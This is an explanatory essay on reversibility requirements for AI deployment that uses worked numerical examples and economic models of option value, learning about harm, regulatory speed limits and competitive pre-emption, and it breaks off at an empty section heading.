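# Reversibility requirements for AI deployment under commercial pressure

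## What a reversibility requirement asks for and why it has a price

A reversibility requirement is a rule that a company may deploy an AI system only if someone can later stop it, withdraw it or undo its effects. Companies can adopt such a rule themselves, and legislatures can impose one. Other industries have long worked with something similar. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for handling AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release, points out that nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts all have emergency stops.

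They want such a plan because testing before release misses faults. Testing methods are young, and some hazards appear only when a model meets other systems or hostile users. People also keep finding ways to make a model more capable after it has passed its tests and gone on sale, for instance by connecting it to software tools. Because developers cannot find every fault before release, they need a way to act on those they find later. Such a plan takes money and time, and a company that spends them may lose customers to a rival that does not.

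A deployment is *reversible* if the developer can end it and so prevent further harm, even if harm already done remains. Harm is *recoverable* if someone can repair it, or compensate the victims, at an acceptable cost once the system has stopped. A hospital that switches off a faulty triage program has reversed the deployment within a minute, but it hasn't helped the patients the program already sent home. A bank may need months to remove a faulty pricing program and still be able to refund every customer it overcharged.

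The phrase "at an acceptable cost" is important here. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is irreversible in one sense, because time passes. That sense is too broad to distinguish one loss from another. Lianos, in *Synthetic futures and competition law*, offers a more usable scale, on which irreversibility is strong where the costs of reversing are insurmountable and weak where they are modest. On that scale reversibility is a matter of degree, and a developer can usually increase it by spending more.

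### Four things that someone might want to undo

The smallest thing a reversibility requirement can cover is a single action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) that schedules meetings. If the agent picks the wrong hour, it can move the meeting. An agent that emails people outside the company cannot take back a message they have read. Signing a contract or completing a sale is also hard to reverse, because another party can now hold the company to it.

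A model version is usually easier to reverse. Suppose a translation app gets a new model on Monday, users complain that it garbles the dosages on medicine labels, and on Tuesday the developer puts last week's model back. This is a *rollback*, which means restoring an earlier version of a model, a program or a set of data. A rollback works only if the developer kept the old version and the surrounding software still runs with it, and it doesn't undo the harm to someone who took the wrong dose on Monday.

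A release is harder to reverse when the developer publishes *open weights*, which anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model produces. A student who has saved such a model to a laptop can keep using it after the developer deletes the download page, and can give a copy to a friend. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their plan because copies like these would make the restrictions they propose largely unenforceable. How much this matters depends on what the model can do, since a copy of a weak model on a laptop is not a hazard.

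People's dependence on a system can also make its deployment hard to reverse. If an accounts office hands its payroll to an AI agent and the clerk who knew how to run it by hand retires two years later, the office can still switch the agent off at any moment, but then nobody gets paid. This is *lock-in*, which means that users or organisations can no longer stop using a system without unacceptable expense or disruption. IMDA warns that this can happen when agents take over the entry-level tasks on which new staff used to learn the job, so that nobody knows the manual process when the agents fail.

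Users' dependence on a model grows without any decision by the developer, so a deployment that was reversible at launch may not be reversible a year later. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model that made up facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that hardly anyone had built on either by then. They expect companies to become less willing to pull a model as more users adopt it and put it to more sensitive uses.

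### The forms a requirement can take, and what each costs

Whoever writes the rule has to decide what the company must be able to do. The cheapest requirement is probably a rollback that the developer has tested before launch. Engineers keep the old model ready, rehearse switching the service back to it, and check that customers' software still works. The developer pays for their time and for keeping two versions in running order. But the old version may have the same fault. In the scheme of O'Brien and colleagues, taking a model off the market can include removing earlier versions when it is unclear whether going back to them would solve the problem.

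*Staged release* means giving a system to a small group first and to wider groups as evidence comes in. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, did this with AI coding assistants. In October 2025 it gave two of them to its own developers only, barred connections to outside tool servers, and allowed their use only on lower-risk systems. When IMDA published the case in May 2026, GovTech was just beginning to extend access to developers in other agencies, with outside contractors to follow. In the months between, it had set up central logging, fixed network problems and cut the number of approvals developers had to click through. The drawback was that developers in other agencies waited about seven months for tools that GovTech itself considered productive.

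A company can also apply the condition action by action. Dayos, a Singapore automation firm whose case IMDA reproduces, scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review it. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, scored as low in severity and fully reversible, and the agent handles those alone. It proposes a fix for another 30%, which an engineer must approve. It does not touch the last 10%, which include security changes. Dayos therefore still pays engineers to work on four requests in ten, though it also saves $121,000 a year in licences for the system that the agent replaced. The sorting looks sensible, except that it puts requests for access in the fully reversible group. An administrator can revoke access that the agent granted by mistake, but that may not undo the harm if the wrong person has already read a file.

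Most people use "reversibility" to mean the power to shut a system down, but a developer can also take milder measures. O'Brien and colleagues list blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs, and forbidding high-stakes uses. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company brings back an hourly limit on prompts and exempts customers such as emergency services. A full shutdown does much more harm. It can break the applications that customers have built and send those customers to a competitor, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could lead to deaths. Part of the expense comes well before any emergency, since the developer has to keep control of the weights, write contracts that allow it to cut customers off, and arrange a fallback for them.

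A waiting period requires less engineering, but the developer must hold back a finished system for a fixed time while testers, outside researchers or regulators examine it. This delays both revenue and the benefits to users, and the delayed benefits are the larger loss if the system is good. The delay is useful only if new information arrives during it. Some harms can be found through study and others only through use, and formal models of learning treat the two very differently.

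The last form is a repair fund, money that the company sets aside before launch to put right what goes wrong. It ties up capital and leaves the system running, so it suits harm that can be repaired. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes losses that such a fund cannot make up for, because nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs or because whatever can be done is not enough.

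### The precautionary principle

The legal idea behind reversibility requirements is older than modern AI. Its best-known text is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, states that face threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not put off cost-effective protective measures merely because the science is not yet certain. This modest rule removes one excuse for inaction. It applies only above a threshold of harm, requires only cost-effective measures, and takes each state's capabilities into account.

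Lawyers call this the weak version, and Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, does not object to it. He criticizes the strong version, under which regulators must act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He finds it in the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, which states that if "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed", and in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, issued by a meeting of environmentalists. The Wingspread Declaration puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and, unlike the weak version, is not limited to serious or irreversible damage. For AI, a strong rule would require the developer to demonstrate safety before launch, and doubt would count against deployment.

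Sunstein objects that a regulator who consistently followed the strong version of the principle could do nothing, because acting and refraining both carry risks and the principle rules out both. He gives three reasons why refraining is risky. A ban forgoes benefits, as when slow drug approval protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from them. A ban can also create substitute risks, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. Finally, regulation costs money, which may lead to deaths because poorer people are less healthy. He cites estimates ranging from one death per $7 million of regulatory spending to one per $50 million, but he does not vouch for them and researchers dispute the mechanism, so this reason is the weakest. The first reason is enough to show the problem for AI. A regulator who must prevent every possible harm would have to block a diagnostic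 system because it may misread scans, but also approve it because patients may die without it.

Sunstein argues that precaution seems to give clear advice because people feel losses more keenly than gains they never had, so they readily see the harm from a new technology but barely notice the benefit they would forgo. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics teaching site at the University of Texas, applies this argument to AI. It weighs AI's contributions to vaccine development and protein modelling against the dangers, and concludes that the precautionary principle adds no certainty to a comparison in which both sides are so poorly known.

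A good reply from defenders is to narrow the principle to catastrophic or irreversible losses. Sunstein himself gives the most careful version in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm, and who know little about its size or likelihood, should buy an "option" to prevent it later. This means spending money or accepting delay now to keep a choice open until they know more. A separate rule for catastrophes calls for special precautions against the worst case. Lianos reports a related repair by the philosopher Daniel Steel, who adds the constraints that uncertainty must not lead to paralysis and that a precaution must be in proportion to how plausible and severe the threat is.

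Others deny that the risks are as evenly spread as the objection implies. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* argues that offshore oil drilling risks catastrophic and irreversible damage, while saving the same energy through conservation carries no appreciable risk, so a regulator who prefers conservation faces no dilemma. That seems right when an alternative has almost no drawbacks, but it is less clear how many AI deployments have such an alternative.

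Narrowing the principle does not fully answer the objection either, because a patient who dies while a useful system sits in a waiting period has also suffered an irreversible loss. But it does change the question to how large a premium Sunstein's regulator should accept.

### What reversibility is worth in a simple case

Suppose a system yields +10 per period if it is safe and −30 per period if it is harmful, and the probability that it is safe is 0.8. There are two periods, weighted equally, and everyone learns at the end of the first whether the system is safe, even if the developer has not deployed it. The developer can deploy irreversibly now, wait one period and deploy only if the system proves safe, or deploy now but keep the ability to stop.

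| Choice | Total if safe | Total if harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible deployment now | +20 | −60 | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4 |
| Waiting one period | +10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Reversible deployment now | +20 | −30 | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10 |

Deploying irreversibly is worth 4 and never deploying is worth 0, so a developer who compared only those two options would deploy. Waiting is worth 8. Compared with irreversible deployment, it gives up one period's gain if the system is safe but avoids both periods' harm if it is not. The difference of 4 is an *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Reversible deployment is better still, because it collects the early gain and limits the harm to one period.

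The most that anyone should pay for reversibility depends on what would happen without it. If the company would otherwise wait, the maximum is 2 (10 − 8). If it would deploy irreversibly, the maximum is 6 (10 − 4). Suppose rollback, contracts and fallback systems together cost 3. Reversible deployment is then worth 7, which is less than waiting (8) but more than irreversible deployment (4). Two people can therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether reversibility is worth its cost, because one assumes the company would otherwise have waited and the other assumes it would have deployed anyway.

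The ranking also depends on how likely the system is to be safe. Reversible deployment beats waiting only if the probability of safety is above 0.75, the point at which the first period breaks even on its own. At 0.7, reversible deployment is worth 5 and waiting is worth 7. The system is more likely to be safe than harmful, but the first period loses 2 on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30), so launching early lowers the expected total even with an off switch. At 0.9 the order changes again, with reversible deployment worth 15, irreversible deployment 12 and waiting 9.

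The severity of the harm matters more. If the harm rises from 30 to 100 a period and the probability of safety stays at 0.8, the value of reversible deployment falls to −4 and that of irreversible deployment to −24, while the value of waiting stays at 8. Being able to stop after one period doesn't help if one period is enough to do terrible damage, which is a reason to keep a separate rule for catastrophes, as Sunstein does.

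The same calculation can include repair. If the company could undo the original first-period harm of 30 by spending 10, the value of reversible deployment would rise from 10 to 14. But paying the victims 30 in compensation would only move the loss from them to the company, leaving the total value at 10.

It does change what the company wants to do, though. Suppose the company keeps all of the gains but bears only a third of the harm, so that a harmful system costs it 10 a period. To the company, irreversible deployment is now worth 12, reversible deployment 14 and waiting 8. It would rank waiting last and pay at most 2 for the ability to stop, even though that ability is worth 6 to everyone together. Principle 16 of the Rio Declaration endorses the usual remedy, that the polluter should in principle bear the cost of pollution. A repair fund large enough to cover the whole harm would do the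 same for an AI developer and bring the company's figures back to those in the table.

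## When waiting pays: models of learning about harm

Two economics papers published in 1974 explain why a planner should hesitate before doing something irreversible. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who can develop a natural area now, or preserve it and decide again later. Claude Henry analysed the same kind of choice in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. They found that if the planner will know more by the time of the second decision, developing now needs a larger average benefit to justify it than it otherwise would, because only preservation leaves both choices open. This holds even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

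In the two-period example (+10 a period if the system is safe, −30 if it is harmful), irreversible deployment is worth 4. A planner who waits will know by the second period whether the system is safe. One who overlooks this treats the second period as an ordinary bet, values waiting at 2 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30), and deploys. One who accounts for it values waiting at 8, because they would deploy only if the system is safe (0.8 × 10), and so waits. Arrow and Fisher called this correction, here 6, *quasi-option value*.

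The result can fail. The value of waiting stays at 2 if no information arrives during the wait, or if the information would not change anyone's decision, for instance because a company that bears little of the harm would carry on regardless. Waiting may also destroy options if people die in the meantime. And the planner in these models learns simply because time passes. If the only way to learn is to go ahead, waiting keeps the choice open but gives the planner no better basis for making it. Economists who model AI reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about whether learning requires going ahead.

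### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that the passage of time alone reveals whether a new technology is harmful. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may lead to a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have harmful uses across many sectors, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. If a disaster occurs, each sector using the new technology has some probability of being unable to switch back. For example, they suggest that once pupils and teachers rely on language models, it may be impossible to remove the models from schools even if they prove to harm learning.

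Write µ for the probability that a disaster will come at some point, and λ for the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming. Every year without one makes people more confident, and µ changes at the rate

−λ × µ × (1 − µ).

Acemoglu and Lensman start µ, the probability that a disaster is coming, at 20%. They set λ, its arrival rate, at 5% a year, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, µ falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. Society learns equally fast whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has, because the formula for µ doesn't include the number of sectors that have adopted it.

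A sector should switch when

gain this year > µ × λ × η × loss from being stuck.

Here η is the probability that the sector cannot return to the old technology. The loss from being stuck is the value of all the output the old technology would have produced from then on, plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds the value of its output. The safest sectors therefore switch first, and more dangerous ones follow as µ falls.

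If η is zero, the right-hand side disappears and a sector should switch as soon as the new technology is more productive. All of the precautionary delay in this model therefore comes from irreversibility. This apparently strong argument for being able to switch back depends partly on the assumption that everyone notices the disaster the moment it happens, and that a sector that can go back does so at once and suffers no damage. The model leaves out harm done before a system is switched off, such as harm to patients whom a faulty triage program sent home.

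In the numerical example, half of the sectors that have switched could not switch back after a disaster, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%. By the formula, the first sector would not switch until about year 18, partly because the two technologies start out equally good and the early gains are small. An AI tool that is already much better than what it replaces would pass the test sooner.

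If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years, even though the technology improves faster. One reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman tie damage to capability, so a technology that improves faster also becomes dangerous faster. The other is that people in the model discount the future at 4% a year, only slightly faster than output grows, so benefits that arrive decades late are worth nearly as much as benefits today and waiting loses little. This assumes a household that lives forever, and a 70-year-old would probably judge a 60-year rollout differently.

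Private firms in the model bear only part of the damage, so they switch too early. They may also switch in the wrong order, since a use that is disastrous for the public, such as Acemoglu and Lensman's example of AI-made disinformation on social media, can be profitable for the firm. They show that a regulator could correct firms' choices by taxing use at a separate rate for each sector, with higher rates where firms are more likely to be unable to switch back. A regulator without enough information to set those rates can still help by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

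Acemoglu and Lensman say that they made learning independent of adoption mostly for simplicity, and that early adoption might in practice speed it up.

### Learning by deployment

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that a harm can come to light only if people are using the system, and that someone is more likely to notice it when more people do. In the first of the model's two periods, a planner chooses the share x of the economy that adopts AI, between 0 and 1. If the system is harmful, the probability that this becomes known before the second period is also x. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the system is harmful, a damage d.

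With one assumption changed, the two-period example fits this model when b = 10, d = 40 (so a harmful system yields −30) and the probability of harm is 0.2.

| Choice | Value if time alone reveals harm | Value if only use reveals harm |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting one period | 8 | 2 |
| Irreversible deployment now | 4 | 4 |
| Reversible deployment now | 10 | 10 |

In the second case, a developer who waits learns nothing. Waiting therefore does worse than irreversible deployment by 2, whereas in the first case it did better by 4. The system, its benefits and its dangers are the same in both cases. Reversible deployment is best in both, but its lead over waiting grows from 2 to 8, so the ability to stop is worth four times as much to a developer who would otherwise wait.

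Most real cases probably lie between the two columns. Gans calls the first kind of learning "lab learning" and assumes the lab finds an existing harm with some probability, written here as s. In the example, waiting is then worth 2 + 6s. This is more than irreversible deployment once s passes one third, so waiting can be better even if testers miss the harm more often than they find it. A regulator considering a waiting period before an irreversible release therefore needs a rough estimate of how likely testers are to find the harm if it exists.

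Learning by deployment can even justify launching a system that loses money on average at first. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.3. The first period then loses 2 on average. If time alone reveals harm, it is better to wait (7) than to deploy reversibly (5). If only use reveals harm, a developer who waits will never find the bet attractive and ends up with 0, while reversible deployment is still worth 5. When both periods count equally, reversible deployment is worthwhile as long as

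probability of harm < 2b / (b + d),

which is 40% in the example. Without learning the limit would be b/d, or 25%. (Gans's draft of January 2024 prints the first formula with a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from the payoffs he sets out.)

Gans's model gives less encouragement to speed when adoption is irreversible. With the example's numbers, the expected value of adopting a share x in the first period is

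2 + 8x − 6x².

Adopting nothing is worth 2 and adopting everything is worth 4, as in the table. But the best choice is to adopt two thirds, which is worth about 4.7. Up to that point, more adoption is worthwhile because it brings early benefits and makes it more likely that a harm will surface before the rest of the economy adopts. Beyond that point, it mostly adds to what nobody can undo. Without learning, the planner in this example would have adopted everything at once. So the prospect of learning by deployment slows down a planner who is optimistic about an irreversible technology, but it can speed up a pessimistic one who would otherwise not have adopted at all.

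Which assumption is better depends on the harm. Gans thinks lab learning works where a product behaves in use much as it did in the test, as with many drugs and building materials. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. Generative AI in schools, for example, might demotivate students by making assessment harder, but over a longer time it could also give them personal tuition. A short trial would probably detect only the first effect. Similarly, a social media algorithm can look harmless for weeks and still change how people behave once everyone uses it.

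Learning by deployment has two weaknesses. First, the initial instance of the harm must be survivable. Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he says resemble the harms of earlier information technology. His argument doesn't justify deploying a system to find out whether it can help someone make a pandemic virus. Second, he assumes that if everybody adopts a harmful system, the harm shows within one period. A slower harm, such as a gradual loss of skill among users, would not show in that time, and the planner would wrongly conclude that the system was harmless.

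He also finds that spending to limit the damage, such as on better social security or cyber-defence, makes early deployment less risky but early discovery less valuable, because there is less harm to avoid. When people learn about harm by deploying a system and adoption is reversible, repair funds therefore weaken the case for deploying early in order to learn.

### A speed limit for irreversible scaling

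Some harms become visible only after both wide use and the passage of time. A side effect that takes five years to develop in one user in ten thousand will not show up in a lab or in the first month of a mass release. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning that comes both from increasing a technology's scale and from letting time pass. What people learn in one way may change how they interpret what they learned in the other.

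The technology's scale can rise or stay the same, but it can never fall. If evidence of harm emerges, society can stop further growth but has to live with the scale already reached. Going slowly has value because it keeps the scale low, so halting will still be a useful option later. But if the technology turns out to be good, society will have given up some of its benefits in the meantime.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm controls the scale of a technology and a regulator sets the rules. The firm weighs gains more heavily relative to harms than society does, and it may also know more about the technology than the regulator. The regulator doesn't know how much more the firm knows or how skewed its preferences are. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result for the regulator, across every way the firm might learn and every such preference it might have.

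Their answer is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap L(t) on scale that the regulator announces in each period t. The firm may choose any scale up to the cap at no charge. The cap never falls, and how fast it rises depends on what the regulator has learned by then. The regulator sets it by working out what path of scale she would choose if she ran the technology herself with only her own information.

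In the example, if only use reveals harm and deployment is irreversible, the regulator would choose two thirds of full scale in the first period and full scale in the second if no harm has appeared. A company that bears only a third of the harm would rather deploy at full scale immediately. A first-period cap of two thirds prevents this and raises the value to society from 4 to about 4.7.

Theorem 1 states that the adaptive speed limit achieves the best worst-case outcome. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no rule can do better than the regulator running the technology herself. Under the speed limit, the outcome is never worse than that. A firm that stays at the cap does exactly what the regulator would have done, and a firm that stays below it must have found that keeping the scale low was worth the lost gains. Since society cares more about harm than the firm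 does, caution that is worthwhile for the firm is worthwhile for society too.

Theorem 2 concerns whether the regulator will stick to the rule. Other rules can match the worst-case guarantee at the outset, but the regulator would later have reason to rewrite them. For example, the regulator might rule out the case that justified a provision and then want to drop it. A firm might also behave strategically to influence the revision. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has finitely many possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that has the guarantee and that the regulator would never want to replace with one that is at least as good in every case and better in some. This matters for AI because a company that expects the rule to soften will plan for the softer rule.

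The cap that provides this guarantee depends only on the regulator's information, so it also holds back a firm that has good evidence of safety, unless the firm can get that evidence to the regulator. A regulator who learns little will keep the cap low for a long time. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be set, who should decide and how to monitor it. They don't claim that it is time for a cap, and they regard the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training large models as premature in hindsight, because further scaling caused no significant harm and taught people a great deal.

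They also show that the result holds when waiting does more than provide information. In an extension of the model, a dangerous technology can become safe over time as researchers find remedies and legislatures write rules, but more slowly the larger the technology already is. A speed limit is then worth having even if nobody learns anything while waiting.

### Firms that pilot first

A company can have reasons to avoid commitments it can't reverse, even if no regulator asks it to. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) considers a firm deciding whether to adopt AI while the technology is improving quickly. The firm doesn't know how good next year's AI will be, and harm to outsiders doesn't affect its decision. It cannot recover the money it spends on integrating the system, retraining staff and redesigning its work.

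The firm can deploy now, wait, or run a pilot. Deployment brings benefits straight away but ties the firm to today's system, which will capture only a share ρ of later improvements. Waiting costs nothing and teaches the firm nothing about its own operations. A pilot costs a small sum p and brings in no revenue, but it raises the firm's own ability to use AI from k to k + ℓ. If M is the quality of next year's AI and I the cost of full deployment, the last two choices are worth

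waiting: the discounted average of max(kM − I, 0)

pilot: the discounted average of max((k + ℓ)M − I, 0), minus p.

The "max" represents the firm's option to decline to deploy later. This option lets the firm gain from good surprises and protects it from bad ones, so more uncertainty makes both waiting and running a pilot more attractive. The value of deploying now depends only on the average outcome. A pilot beats waiting exactly when what the firm learns from it is worth more than p.

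In Tewari's example, today's AI has quality 1 and next year's averages 1.8. If an installed system gains 20% of the improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If it gains 80%, the value of immediate deployment rises to 0.358, making it the best choice. Quick progress can therefore make a firm more interested in AI but less willing to commit to the current version. A firm can make early deployment worthwhile by building the system so that its parts are easy to replace, which also gives engineers much of what they need for a rollback.

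Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI, acknowledges that he invented the numbers to show the pattern. He also leaves out the cost of making a system modular, and treats competition only as a fixed charge for being late. Still, the model shows that a staged release can bring some benefit to the company that makes it. According to earlier business strategy research that Tewari cites, a step-by-step decision counts as an option only if there is a real chance to say no. A pilot therefore offers no protection if everyone in the company expects it to become permanent whatever the results.

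### When delay is the irreversible loss

These models assume we know how much benefit is lost by delaying a launch. They don't answer the objection that delay is irreversible too, because patients may die waiting.

The two-period example can account for this objection. The developer who waits already loses the first period's gain, and if that gain consists of lives saved, it should be set higher than 10. When time alone reveals harm, waiting and irreversible deployment are both worth 12 at a gain of 15 a period, and above 15 it is better to deploy. A large enough benefit can therefore outweigh the option value, but the objection needs an estimate of that benefit to show that it does.

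Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supplies very large ones. The subject is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, and he counts only the interests of people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, an immediate launch raises life expectancy compared with never launching whenever

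(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97%.

The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the assumption that the new medicine would give people 1,400 more years. If it raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. The 97% is also only the risk at which average life expectancy breaks even, which is far higher than the risk anyone should accept. Bostrom observes that most people would refuse a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

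Bostrom's models of timing are more useful for the question of waiting. In these models, the risk of catastrophe falls as safety research advances, while people go on dying at about 2.5% a year. If the risk is 20% today, a year's delay raises life expectancy only if it brings the risk below about 18%. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because a short wait is enough, and very slow progress also favours one because even a long wait achieves little. Discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens the best delay, while assuming that life after a successful launch would be twice as good shortens it.

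Bostrom then lets the rate of progress vary, which brings him closer to the advocates of waiting than one would expect from the 97% figure. Researchers can study only a system's predecessors until the system itself exists. He therefore expects a burst of rapid progress in the first weeks or months after it is developed, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, because waiting is most useful when there is most to learn. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, launching soon after good results and holding back after bad ones is better than a fixed pause.

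Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading fits Bostrom's advice about the years before the system exists better than his advice about the months afterwards. A more basic reservation is that the paper leaves out the perspective that includes future generations, as Bostrom warns in the forum version. He notes there that his own 2003 work found that very long delays could be worthwhile from that perspective if they made extinction less likely. The paper's single-digit delays are therefore not advice for readers who give weight to people not yet born.

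Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, measures what delay costs mainly in income. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% for every year that people use it, and each year of use carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth,

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today ($250,000 against consumption of $40,000 per person). With a 1% risk the left side is 6%, less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. With a 2% risk it is 12%, and they should not use it at all.

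As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and at some point they should stop running the AI. That point depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal. Under logarithmic utility, where it does so slowly, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 (the logarithmic case corresponds to 1), they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a risk of 4%. Economists routinely use both descriptions of preferences. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", and his finding is really that the answer is sensitive to the assumptions.

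He reports one exception to the caution that comes with the higher coefficient. If AI also lowers mortality, large existential risks can become acceptable again, because longer lives and the risk of extinction are measured in the same units, and an extra year of life doesn't lose its appeal the way extra money does. Bostrom starts from that assumption. So the two disagree less than one would think from their headline numbers, and how much is lost by delay depends on what the delayed system would have delivered. A company that gets its coding assistant a year late loses a year of higher output, whereas a patient whose treatment is delayed by a year may die before it arrives.

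Jones's planner knows the yearly risk from the start, so it would learn nothing by stopping. In both his model and Bostrom's, the disaster is extinction, after which an off switch is useless. Most systems that companies deploy don't pose that risk. If someone can stop the system and the early harm is bearable, reversible deployment also delivers the early benefits, including any lives saved. Deaths from delay are therefore a strong objection to long waiting periods but a weak one to requiring that the developer be able to switch the system off, unless building that ability would delay the launch.

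## How competition changes the value of waiting

In the two-period example, a developer who waits can still sell to the whole market in the second period. A company with competitors can't count on that. If a hospital signs a five-year contract for one company's scan-reading system in spring, a rival that launches a better-tested system in autumn has lost that customer.

Let s now stand for the share of its later gain that a firm loses by waiting. Waiting was worth 8 to a firm without competitors, so it is now worth

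8 × (1 − s).

Irreversible deployment is worth 4, so waiting is the worse choice once s exceeds one half. The firm then launches the system because waiting has lost value, even though the system is no safer than before.

*Strategic investment under uncertainty* describes two ways a competitor can make waiting less valuable. The firm may know the competitor is coming, which gives waiting a steady cost, or the competitor may arrive at random and cause a sudden loss. In the example, a certain loss of half the later gain and a 50% chance of losing all of it both reduce the value of waiting from 8 to 4. But a fixed s doesn't explain when the competitor launches, because the competitor is also deciding whether to wait.

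### Pre-emption

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies firms that watch each other while deciding when to adopt a new technology. Suppose the technology gets cheaper every month, and two firms would both do best to adopt it in December. One sees that it could adopt in November and have the customers to itself for a while. The other sees this too and considers October. Each step earlier costs more, and the firms stop only when going first is worth no more than going second. With two firms, the threat of pre-emption therefore eliminates the advantage of being first. But if a firm gains little by going first, both may wait and adopt late, which is the best outcome they can share.

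The same thing can happen in the two-period example. Suppose that three firms could launch the system irreversibly, that the first to launch takes the whole market, and that firms launching together split the gains and the harm equally. If all three wait, each gets a third of 8, or about 2.7. A firm that launches while the others wait gets 4. If all three launch, each gets about 1.3, but a firm that held back would get nothing. Each firm therefore does better by launching, whatever the others do, and ends up with half what it would have had if all had waited. This happens even though each firm bears all the harm its own system does.

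With more competitors, firms also launch on weaker evidence of safety. A lone firm would deploy irreversibly only if the probability of safety were above 86%. With two firms, each has a reason to stop waiting above 80%, with three above 78%, and with very many just above 75%, the break-even point for an irreversible launch. Economists who have modelled investment by competing firms find the same pattern. As the number of firms grows, the option value of waiting almost disappears, and firms invest as soon as a project is worth slightly more than it costs.

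The assumption that the first firm takes everything fits AI badly, because developers release new models several times a year and a firm that loses one round can win the next. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny head start can keep rivals out of a race, depending on whether a firm that has fallen behind can overtake the leader. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* examines two firms that invest repeatedly in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, both firms wait and invest together at the date best for society.

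So s probably varies widely between products. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch to a better one in a minute, so a developer that launches a few months late loses little of that person's business. An accounts office that has handed its payroll to a rival's agent is much harder to win over. Lock-in therefore also makes waiting more expensive for other firms.

Competition can also make a firm willing to pay more for an off switch. If s is one quarter, waiting is worth 6 and deploying reversibly is worth 10, so a firm would pay up to 4 for the off switch. Without competitors, it would pay only up to 2. This assumes that building the off switch doesn't delay the launch.

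### When the firm bears only part of the harm

The firms in these examples pay for all the damage they do. Suppose instead that a firm keeps all the gains but pays for only half the harm, so a harmful system costs it 15 per period.

| Choice | Value to everyone together | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting one period | 8 | 8 × (1 − s) |
| Irreversible deployment now | 4 | 10 |
| Reversible deployment now | 10 | 13 |

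Such a firm would deploy irreversibly even if it had no competitors, because doing so is worth 10 to it and waiting is worth only 8. It would pay at most 3 for the ability to stop (13 − 10), while society would pay 6. In this example, a firm without competitors prefers waiting to deploying irreversibly only if it bears more than two thirds of the harm. If it bears less than that, removing its competitors would not make it wait.

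If the delay from making the system stoppable would lose this firm more than about 23% of its business, the firm does better to skip that work. A firm that bore all the harm would accept a loss of up to 60%.

### Racing by cutting precautions

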